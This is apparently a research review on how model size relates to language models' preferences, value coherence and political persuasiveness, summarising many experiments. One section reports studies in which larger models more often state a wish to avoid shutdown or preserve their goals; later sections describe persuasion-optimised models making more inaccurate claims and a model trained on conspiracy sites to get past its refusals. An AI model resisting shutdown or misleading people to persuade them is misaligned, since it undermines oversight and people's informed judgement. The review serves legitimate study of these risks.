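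A preferred outcome did not improve the models' writing, even though they were able to write better and the judges could detect differences in quality. Zhou and Ackerman showed this by changing other parts of the prompt. Adding a direct appeal to do good work produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced the better piece 61.2% of the time.

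The quality of the models' work did vary with what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor offered to fund something plainly harmful, the work was better than work from a prompt with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time. The researchers had picked causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so this looks more like a trained reaction to harmful requests than the pursuit of a ranked list of outcomes.

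The experiment tests only one way a preference could affect behaviour. A model might put no extra effort into an essay for a good cause but still favour that cause when giving advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a related study by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore bias a model's judgements without making it try harder. Neither result shows whether this changes with model size.

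### What models say about being shut down

Researchers have focused on preferences about shutdown because an AI system that wanted to keep running might resist correction. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models of different sizes on large sets of questions about preferences like these. Larger models more often said they wanted to preserve their goals, and further training on human ratings made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid being shut down. These results come from 2022 models and cover only what the models said, not what they did.

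Mazeika and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They described futures in which a model's present preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank those futures along with the ordinary outcomes. Larger models ranked a future lower when it reversed one of their stronger preferences. The researchers caution that this does not show today's models actively resisting changes to their values.

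Hägele and colleagues reused some of the questions from Perez and colleagues to measure how much a model's answers vary. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on questions about self-preservation, accepting changes to training objectives and related subjects, and compared each answer with the one labelled as safe. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variation between attempts, tended to be higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. The results were noisier than those on tests of knowledge, and the published graphs leave out sets of questions with no noticeable trend.

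They also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely. They used software to convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the replies varied. The replies again usually varied more on questions that led to longer reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4's shifting answers about disconnection come from this question set. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it doesn't show how common such shifting answers are.

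The example is also compatible with a coherent overall ranking, because an even split between two answers counts as indifference, which a complete set of preferences allows. It doesn't contradict the 2022 trend either. That trend is an average over many questions, so a model could lean further towards self-preservation on average while answering some questions unpredictably. None of the three models has a published size, so this experiment provides no evidence about whether larger models give steadier answers.

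### Whether the preferences belong to the model or a character

The simulator view attributes a chatbot's preferences to the assistant character that post-training selected. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even across developers. They suspect that pre-training contributes, because these models learn from overlapping text. But every model on their list is a chat model, and developers also train their assistants towards similar standards of conduct, which could produce the same convergence. Testing base models of several sizes would help separate the two causes.

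The same paper also shows how easily one model can produce other sets of preferences. In its experiments, a model answered the same kind of questions after a line such as "You are Joe Biden", and the researchers fitted utilities for each politician. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. If a model can produce a different ranking for each politician, the ranking it gives without such a prompt may also belong to a character.

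A short period of further training can also change the default preferences. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices by a simulated assembly of American citizens. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The number of parameters stayed the same, so a model's preferences depend on more than its size.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's deployment context also affects how it ranks countries. Mazeika's team found that preferences stayed stable when they placed questions after software repair logs. The results may differ because those logs had nothing to do with the choices, whereas a model may infer its role from its deployment context.

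Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, directly compare models of different sizes. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, for example by cancelling everyone's leave during civil unrest, and translated them into seven other languages. Models replied in a paragraph, and GPT-4.1 rated each reply from 1 (strongly reject the measure) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

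Researchers compared Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters, Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and Mistral models with 12 to 123 billion. They found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement in any of the three families. This is evidence against the idea that size pushes values in one direction. It leaves open whether size makes values more coherent, because a model could become more consistent without endorsing more or less.

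Most models endorsed limits on rights more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's average was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Mazeika's team found that GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes barely changed between languages, but they measured only correlation. A model can rank measures in the same order in two languages and still be more willing to endorse all of them in one.

Samway and colleagues also told models to act as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, the two instructions moved the average score by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. By default, Gemma 3 27B was among the models least willing to limit rights, averaging 2.27, but its score rose to almost 5 when it was told to defend government authority. The smaller Gemma 3 models were also easy to steer, so within this family, extra size did not make the stated values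 noticeably harder to replace.

Claude Sonnet 4 still averaged 2.4 when told to defend government authority. Samway and colleagues suggest its safety training in English may explain this, because the model was easier to steer in Romanian and Chinese. If they are right, the stability came from post-training and did not fully carry over to languages the training covered less well.

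## Does size make single written messages more persuasive?

A model can change a reader's mind without having preferences of its own, because a person can choose the position and ask the model to argue for it. The best evidence on whether larger models do this better is an experiment from the spring of 2024. The preprint reported a "log scaling law". Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) interpret the same data more cautiously in the journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

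### The experiment

The researchers tested 22 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families, and two closed models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They trained every open base model on the same 10,000 general instructions with example answers, and did not train any of them specifically to persuade. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Llama 2 7B was about as persuasive after this training as Meta's own post-trained version.

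Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of 10 positions on American policy, for a total of 720. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, and allowing assisted suicide for terminally ill patients. The researchers compared these messages with one human-written message per position, each of which an earlier study had found persuasive.

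The participants were 25,982 American adults. Of these, 75% read a model's message, 5% read a human's, and 20% read nothing. All of them then used a scale from 0 to 100 to answer four questions about their assigned position.

The researchers sorted the models into four groups by size and gave each group about the same number of readers. Fourteen models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, while the two largest groups contained only two models each. Each small model therefore had roughly 350 readers and each of the four largest had roughly 2,400, so the estimates for individual small models are much less precise.

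### What the slope implies

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.07 to 7.48). No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. (The average size was 37.9 billion parameters, a figure that the two closed models pull up. The median was 7 billion.)

The main analysis fitted a straight line to persuasive effect against the natural logarithm of size. The slope was 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87), so the predicted difference between two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters is:

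difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

For a tenfold increase, this is 1.26 × 2.303, or about 2.9 points. The table applies the same formula to other increases.

| Increase in size | Predicted gain | Range from the slope's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 0.9 points | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Tenfold | 2.9 points | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| 7 billion to 300 billion | 4.7 points | 2.4 to 7.0 |
| 70 million to 300 billion | 10.5 points | 5.4 to 15.6 |

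On this line, a tenfold increase in model size adds 2.9 points, which is half the average effect. That is a substantial gain, but each further gain of 2.9 points requires another tenfold increase.

The 300 billion figure is the assumed size of the two closed models. If they are larger, the same gain is spread over a wider range of sizes, so the slope is shallower. Hackenburg and colleagues got similar results with assumed sizes up to and beyond a trillion. The slope also remained when they accounted for differences between model families, and when they left out the smallest model, Pythia-70M.

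The slope varied considerably between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Messages about affirmative action had little effect, and size added little. Both the average effect and the gain from size were much larger for messages about privatising veterans' healthcare. According to the preprint, size may matter more on some issues, or it may raise the effect by a similar proportion on every issue, which would mean a larger gain in points where people are easier to persuade.

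After adjusting for model size, the standard deviation in persuasiveness was 3.42 points between messages and 0.98 between models, so a reader's response depended more on which message they saw than on which model of a given size wrote it.

### A small model level with the largest

If the line were exactly right, a model with 300 billion parameters would beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. Yet in direct comparisons, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. Llama 2 13B performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

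Chance may be part of the explanation. Suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a reasonable guess for a 100-point scale. With 350 readers for one model and 2,400 for the other, the margin of error on the difference is almost 3 points either way, and variation between messages makes it wider. The experiment could easily miss a real gap of 2 or 3 points. With 14 small models in the experiment, one or two would also probably look better than they are. The comparison shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can come close to the largest ones, but it can't establish that they are equally persuasive.

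A straight line may also be the wrong shape, because it gives all models from 70 million parameters up the same slope. If most of the improvement comes among the smallest models, the line will overstate the gain from 7 billion to 300 billion.

### The predicted ceiling

To look into this, the researchers fitted several other curves to the individual answers. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which in its usual form is:

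y = c + (d − c) / (1 + (N₀ / N)^k)

Here y is average agreement, c is the level the curve starts from, and d is the ceiling it approaches. N₀ is the size at which the curve is halfway between c and d, and k controls how steeply it rises. The straight line has no ceiling.

Predictions for models larger than any in the experiment depend heavily on the choice of curve. On the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The straight line implies gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. A power law, which Hackenburg and colleagues also tried, implies a gain of perhaps as much as 5 points. They note that the difference between 1 point and 5 could decide an election.

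The evidence for the ceiling is weaker than these predictions might suggest. In one check, the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the straight line and 1.51 for the power law, so all three did about equally well. The Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra constants, favoured the log-logistic curve over the line by about 9 units, a moderate to substantial advantage. The stricter Bayesian information criterion favoured it by less than 2.

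In the main analysis, adding terms that let the line bend did not significantly improve its fit. But the log-logistic curve's advantage grew when the researchers assumed that the two closed models had 1.7 trillion parameters each, as unconfirmed reports suggest.

So the data fit either a ceiling on persuasiveness or slow, continuing growth. They can't settle the question alone, because only two of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, and only their developers know how many those two had. Hackenburg and colleagues think they may have found a reason to expect persuasiveness to level off, which would help.

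### Whether larger models just complete the task

The researchers gave each message a task completion score from 0 to 3, with one point for each requirement it met:

- The message is legible, meaning that its spelling, punctuation and grammar are mostly correct.
- It is mostly about the assigned issue.
- It mostly argues for the assigned side.

Two of the researchers independently rated a sample of 200 messages and agreed on 96.8% of their judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the full set. Its agreement was lowest, at 91.5%, when judging which side a message took.

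The researchers also measured each message's length, variety of vocabulary, ease of reading, and use of moral and emotional language. Only task completion significantly predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less seemed to have no persuasive effect, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both scored the maximum.

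The researchers then added task completion to the main analysis, which in effect compares models of different sizes with the same task completion score. The slope for size shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, while task completion still predicted persuasiveness.

This pattern supports the view that size helps only until a model writes coherently and on topic. If it is right, larger models can't become more persuasive by improving in these ways, because the best models already meet all three requirements in every message. The preprint says that task completion "appears to account for larger models' persuasive advantage". The journal version calls it only a "potential mediator", meaning a possible link in the causal chain from size to persuasion, and advises readers to treat the conclusion as tentative. A summary from Bocconi University, where one of the researchers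 works, is less careful and presents the larger models' advantage as simply a higher chance of writing a legible and relevant message.

### How far to trust that explanation

The researchers had good reason to be cautious in the journal version, because they registered their main analysis in advance but not this one. After the experiment, they looked at several features of the messages and followed up the one that fit the results. That is a sensible way to find an explanation, but a new experiment would test it better.

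Task completion also rises closely with model size, so a regression has trouble separating their effects, and the estimate for each becomes less certain. The loss of statistical significance is therefore weak evidence that size has no effect of its own. The shift in the size estimate towards zero is stronger evidence. Many of the models scored near the maximum on task completion despite large differences in size, and if size had mattered much among them, some of its effect should have remained after controlling for task completion.

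Poor writing by the smallest models probably explains much of the increase in persuasiveness with model size, since unreadable messages are unlikely to persuade. Messages from Pythia-70M were often incoherent or off topic. Eight of the people assigned to it (2.17%) left before the end, compared with 0.52% of people overall, but eight is too few to bias the results much. Dropping Pythia-70M did not remove the increase, but several other very small models remained in the sample.

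Five of the six smallest models belong to the Pythia family, which was trained on much less text than newer families, so the smallest models also tend to be the least trained. The analysis that adjusted for model family makes it less likely that this explains the overall slope, but it can't show how well a tiny model with better training would write.

The score is also very coarse. A dull but clear message and a brilliant one both earn 3 points. If larger models find better arguments or choose more convincing facts, the score won't reflect that. The researchers acknowledge that task completion may partly be a proxy for qualities they didn't measure. Their data also can't show that coherence causes the improvement, because they observed how coherent each model's messages were rather than assigning coherence at random.

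A better test would show new readers equal numbers of messages from models of every size, using only messages that score 3. If the explanation is right, messages from a model with 1 billion parameters should persuade about as well as those from a model with 70 billion. Researchers could also garble some of a large model's messages to see whether they become only as persuasive as a small model's. The original messages and data are public, so a rough version of the first test would need no new participants.

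### What the result covers

The estimated ceiling was about 12 points above the control group. Hackenburg and colleagues expect their findings to apply to short political messages from models with no special training in persuasion and given no information about the reader. They think such training could raise the ceiling, even if size makes no more difference than it did here.

The limit may also come from the format. A 200-word message can change a person's view of immigration or healthcare only so much, whoever writes it, and the human messages were no more persuasive than those of the best models. A larger model might have abilities that it can't use in a short text, such as answering a particular reader's objections.

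The sample had a higher share of liberals, Democrats and women than the American population. The researchers argue that this would probably raise or lower all the effects together without changing the shape of the curve. The developers of the two closed models might also have trained them to be less persuasive, which would hide any gain in persuasiveness from size. The researchers consider this unlikely, since both models wrote every message they were asked for and ranked among the most persuasive.

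### Anthropic's comparison of model generations

A slightly earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024), seemed to show a clearer benefit from larger models. It compared five of Anthropic's own models, two from its "compact" line (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku) and three from its "frontier" line (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus).

The study used 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, with one claim on each side. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words for it, and rated their support again. The study measured persuasiveness as the change between the two ratings. Each model wrote under four different prompts, and the most persuasive arguments came from the prompt that allowed the model to invent facts and sources.

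In both model lines, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. Claude 3 Opus scored highest among the models, and its score did not differ significantly from the human writers' score. Anthropic concluded that persuasiveness increases "as models get larger and more capable".

The results link persuasiveness to capability more clearly than to size, because successive generations of models differ in more than size. Comparing Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus comes closest to testing size, since they belong to the same generation. Opus scored higher, but this is only one pair of models, and their training may also have differed.

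We also can't compare the size of the effects with those in the 24-model experiment, because Anthropic had no group that rated a claim twice without reading an argument for it. Instead, it checked for random changes of opinion by showing people arguments against facts such as the freezing point of water, and these arguments barely changed their ratings. People may also have stayed close to their first rating because they had just given it. Most kept the same rating or raised it by one point.

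### Later tests

In their survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, since updated to cover studies up to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) call size a crucial factor but accept that its benefits diminish. Most of their other examples involve far fewer models. In one, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave more persuasive reasons for preferring one argument to another than the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions did. In another, a 7-billion-parameter model was worse than larger ones at making a text more or less persuasive when told to. This result fits the task completion explanation quite well, since the small model's weakness was in following the instruction.

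Other examples in the survey compare generations of models. One study found that political messages by ChatGPT were more persuasive than those by the older GPT-3, but ChatGPT had also received much more post-training.

OpenAI (2024) reported a different kind of test in the system card for its o1 reasoning models. It estimated how often people would consider a model's argument more persuasive than a randomly chosen human one. The estimates for GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini were all roughly 80% to 90%. o1-mini scored similarly to the others even though it belongs to a smaller product line, but the models' sizes are unpublished. Judging an argument to be persuasive is also different from changing one's mind after reading it.

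The later British experiments on conversation included single messages of about 200 words, which allow a comparison of two newer models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4o were 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than its written messages. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives the effect of the messages alone, about 7.2 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. The researchers believe GPT-4.5 is considerably larger, so these figures fit the idea that written messages gain little from extra size once a model is already very capable. However, the figures come from separate studies, and neither model's size is public.

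Comparisons across studies are a poor substitute for a controlled test. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match human persuaders. But about 76% of the variation between the estimates could not be explained by chance. The choice of model, the subject and the form of the exchange all seemed to contribute, and there were too few studies to separate the effect of model size from other factors.

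Some researchers save time and money by having models persuade other models. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) did this with Qwen1.5 chat models of 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Larger persuaders were only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less, while the size of the model being persuaded mattered much more. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models had a significant advantage in one-round tests, but the average gains were modest, from near zero to 0.23 on the paper's own scale. The strongest models in that comparison also came from different developers.

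The agreement between the Qwen1.5 result and the experiment on people is encouraging, but it is weak evidence. In 2024, Anthropic used models in place of human readers and found that the models' scores did not correlate well with human judgements. It suggested that models may be biased towards their own arguments, or may tend to agree with any argument.

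## Does size make models more persuasive in conversation?

A conversation gives a model more room to persuade than a 200-word message does, because it can answer a person's objections and bring in new facts over several replies. The best evidence on whether larger models are more persuasive in conversation comes from three British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments were published in *Science*, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). Larger open models were more persuasive, but one change in post-training seems to have mattered as much as a hundredfold increase in compute.

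### The three experiments

The experiments covered 19 models, 707 political issues and about 91,000 conversations. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, but a summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357. The larger figure probably counts people once for each time they took part.

Each participant rated three statements about one issue on a scale from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, talked with a model and then rated the statements again. People could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. When the researchers contacted people a month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

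The clearest evidence on scale comes from the first experiment's ten open base models, which belong to the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 families and range from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The researchers trained all ten on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so post-training can't explain the differences between them. They also tested models that their developers had post-trained, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

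### What ten times the compute adds

Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale as effective compute and fitted a straight line to persuasive effect against its logarithm.

| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |

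The largest of the ten open models took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as the smallest. On the trend line for open models, that difference corresponds to a gain of about 6.8 points, which is large for a single conversation about politics.

This gain is tied to compute, which grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Ten times the parameters with the same amount of text means ten times the compute and a predicted gain of 1.83 points. With ten times the text as well, compute rises a hundredfold and the predicted gain is about 3.7 points. The Llama 3 models learned from 15 trillion tokens and the Qwen1.5 models from 2.4 to 4 trillion, so the largest model in the comparison also had far more text than the smallest. A regression on compute can't separate the effect of parameters from the effect of text.

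Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could bring greater returns in conversation than in written messages, where a tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. The slopes for conversation and writing don't show this, because the first is measured against compute and the second against parameters, and the studies used different issues in different countries.

For models with their developers' own post-training, the interval includes both zero and the gain among open models, so it can't show on its own that scale has stopped helping. But the researchers also tested whether the slopes for the two groups differ, and found a significant difference of 1.41 points (0.13 to 2.76). The most likely explanation is that differences in post-training obscure the effect of scale. The compute figures are also uncertain, since outsiders estimated them. The figure for GPT-4.5 is based on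 remarks by industry insiders that it took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

In the third experiment, how the closed models ranked in persuasiveness depended little on scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.76 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.51 and Grok-3 by 9.05. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.5 took more than five times as much compute as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about twelve times as much.

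The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.62 points. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as equal in scale and attribute the gap to post-training. OpenAI has not published the size of either, so this is an inference, though a reasonable one for two versions released under the same name. On the trend line for all models, a hundredfold increase in compute would add 3.19 points, and matching the gap between the two versions would take about 160 times the compute.

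### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it changed GPT-4o, so the difference in persuasiveness between its versions can't show which kind of training helps. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried two training methods of their own on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

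The other method used a reward model, which scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points on average. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with or slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The line for open models predicts a similar gain, about 3.1 points, from replacing the 8-billion-parameter model with the 405-billion one, which took 50 times as much compute.

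Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. But a much larger closed model chose every reply the small model sent, and training the larger model required tens of thousands of conversations with real people. Since the method left the small model's parameters unchanged, the experiment shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can sometimes write replies this persuasive, but not that it can identify them itself.

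The reward model helped closed models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models' replies to any one message are so similar that using the reward model to select among them changes little.

A small French study had more success with supervised fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state. The readers did not talk with a model. Some read texts by Llama 3.1 8B at one of three successive stages of training, and others read texts by GPT-4 or neutral texts.

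| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement (the study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same model after further training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same model after learning to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on conspiracy websites came first because the original model often refused to write persuasive text, even after modifications to reduce refusals. Training on persuasive arguments then raised the effect by about 73%, while the final stage made no significant difference.

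These models probably started with different abilities. The British researchers fine-tuned chat models that could already argue for a position when told to. A model that had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites may have had more to learn about arguing for a claim, so the gain may partly reflect better task completion.

An 8-billion-parameter model also beat GPT-4 by a wide margin in this study, but that is poor evidence that size doesn't matter. GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, although GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the single-message experiment. Something about the prompts or the texts may have made GPT-4 less persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis, which they acknowledge was an oversight.

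### Facts and accuracy

In the British experiments, the models that changed the most minds were generally those that gave people the most facts. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. One only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described strategies such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. The most persuasive prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the prompt that described no strategy.

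Adapting arguments to the individual mattered much less. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added 0.43 points on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Across all conditions, variation in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

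The number of claims can't fully explain the gains in persuasion. In the open models, the reward model added about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it added to persuasion. Most of the gain must have come from other features of the replies it chose, such as which facts they used or how well they answered the person. The prompts also changed more than the number of claims, so the 0.30 figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding one claim.

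Many of the models' claims were inaccurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% scored above 50. The most persuasive conditions were usually less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate overall than the less persuasive version from August 2024. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points.

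False claims don't seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims more likely appear because a model trying to supply 25 facts in one conversation runs out of ones it can state accurately.

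Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, perhaps because they know more. So the loss of accuracy comes from optimizing a given model to persuade, rather than from scale. This optimization can cancel the accuracy gained from size, as it may have done with GPT-4.5. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the uniformly trained Llama 3.1 8B.

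### Whether the gain contradicts a coherence ceiling

In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that size had no clear effect beyond helping models complete the task. But in conversation, persuasion rose with scale among open models up to 405 billion parameters. The researchers fitted both a straight line and a curve to these results, and the curve predicted them no better.

This is only moderate evidence that there is no ceiling, because a gradual levelling off would be hard to detect with about a dozen estimates from two model families. The single-message data had the same weakness.

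The ceiling may also be higher in conversation, because staying coherent is harder. A model has to keep arguing for the same side for up to ten turns while a person disagrees, asks questions or changes the subject. Larger models were better at keeping to a role in the long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied. Small models in the British experiments might have lost persuasiveness by conceding points or drifting off the issue. Scoring each conversation for task completion, as the researchers did with the written messages, would show how often this happened.

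Another possible explanation is that larger models know more. Unlike the previous explanation, this one conflicts with a strict coherence ceiling. Any model that writes clearly can fill 200 words with good arguments, but it needs to know far more to supply relevant facts for nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues report that scale made models more persuasive to the extent that it increased the number of claims they made. If so, the advantage of larger models in conversation isn't only clearer writing.

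The two findings can both be right. Extra size may add little to a short message once a model writes well, but still help in a conversation, where the model can draw on more information. The results do count against the broader claim that size stops mattering for persuasion once a model's text is coherent. The most useful further test would compare small and large open models only in conversations where both stay on topic, argue the assigned side and make about the same number of claims.

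### Trials against expert humans

Newer models persuade better than skilled people do, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders. The trials were first released in June 2026 and have since been extended. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

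All the human persuaders except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues for everyone and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically already held about 10,000 conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
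|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Crowd workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, and see what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance. No individual in the first two trials had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

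The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. Without limits, it wrote 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, its effect fell by 4.2 points. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

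Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's usual lead to the amount of information it provides. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants rated the limited AI lower, especially on the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

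The tie doesn't fully fit this account. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many and still did no better. Either extra claims matter less when they have to fit into a short message, or the debaters had some other strength that made up for the difference. The limits also changed both speed and length, so the trial can't show which mattered more.

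None of these trials varied model size. All six models are closed, and none is small. The trials show how persuasive leading models have become, but not why. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best, which could be due to either its size or its training. The experiment with limits provides indirect evidence about size. Shortening a model's replies without changing its parameters reduced its persuasiveness more than the 2025 line would predict from removing 99% of the compute.

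In a further trial, Claude Opus 4.6 and the canvassers tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve rather than present many general facts, because they had found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that dense information was less effective at getting people to act.

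The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The trials may understate how persuasive people can be in other settings, since the persuaders were strangers to their listeners and had to type every word.

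### Models persuading models

Tests where one model tries to persuade another make it easy to compare open models of different sizes. In the Qwen1.5 experiment, the persuader's size made little difference.

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found something similar in newer models. They used a small and a large model from each of the Gemma (4 and 27 billion parameters), Llama (8 and 70 billion) and Qwen (7 and 72 billion) families, along with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Two models separately answered a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it was sarcastic, and explained their answers. When they disagreed, one saw the other's answer and explanation, then answered again.

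The researchers repeated each step ten times and calculated an influence score, the change in how often the listener gave the other model's answer. If the listener called a text sarcastic in one of ten attempts before reading the other model's explanation and in eight of ten afterward, the score would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Scores above 0.5 were common.

Larger models were more persuasive on average across all pairs, but most of that advantage came from pairs in which a model talked to a copy of itself. When a small and a large model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as influential as the large ones. Only the small Qwen model was clearly less influential than its larger counterpart.

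The pairs of identical models deserve less weight. Two copies of a model can disagree only on texts where the model's answer varies, so their scores come only from those texts, which differ between the small model and the large one. The pairs of different sizes are a fairer test, and they show little sign that size helps.

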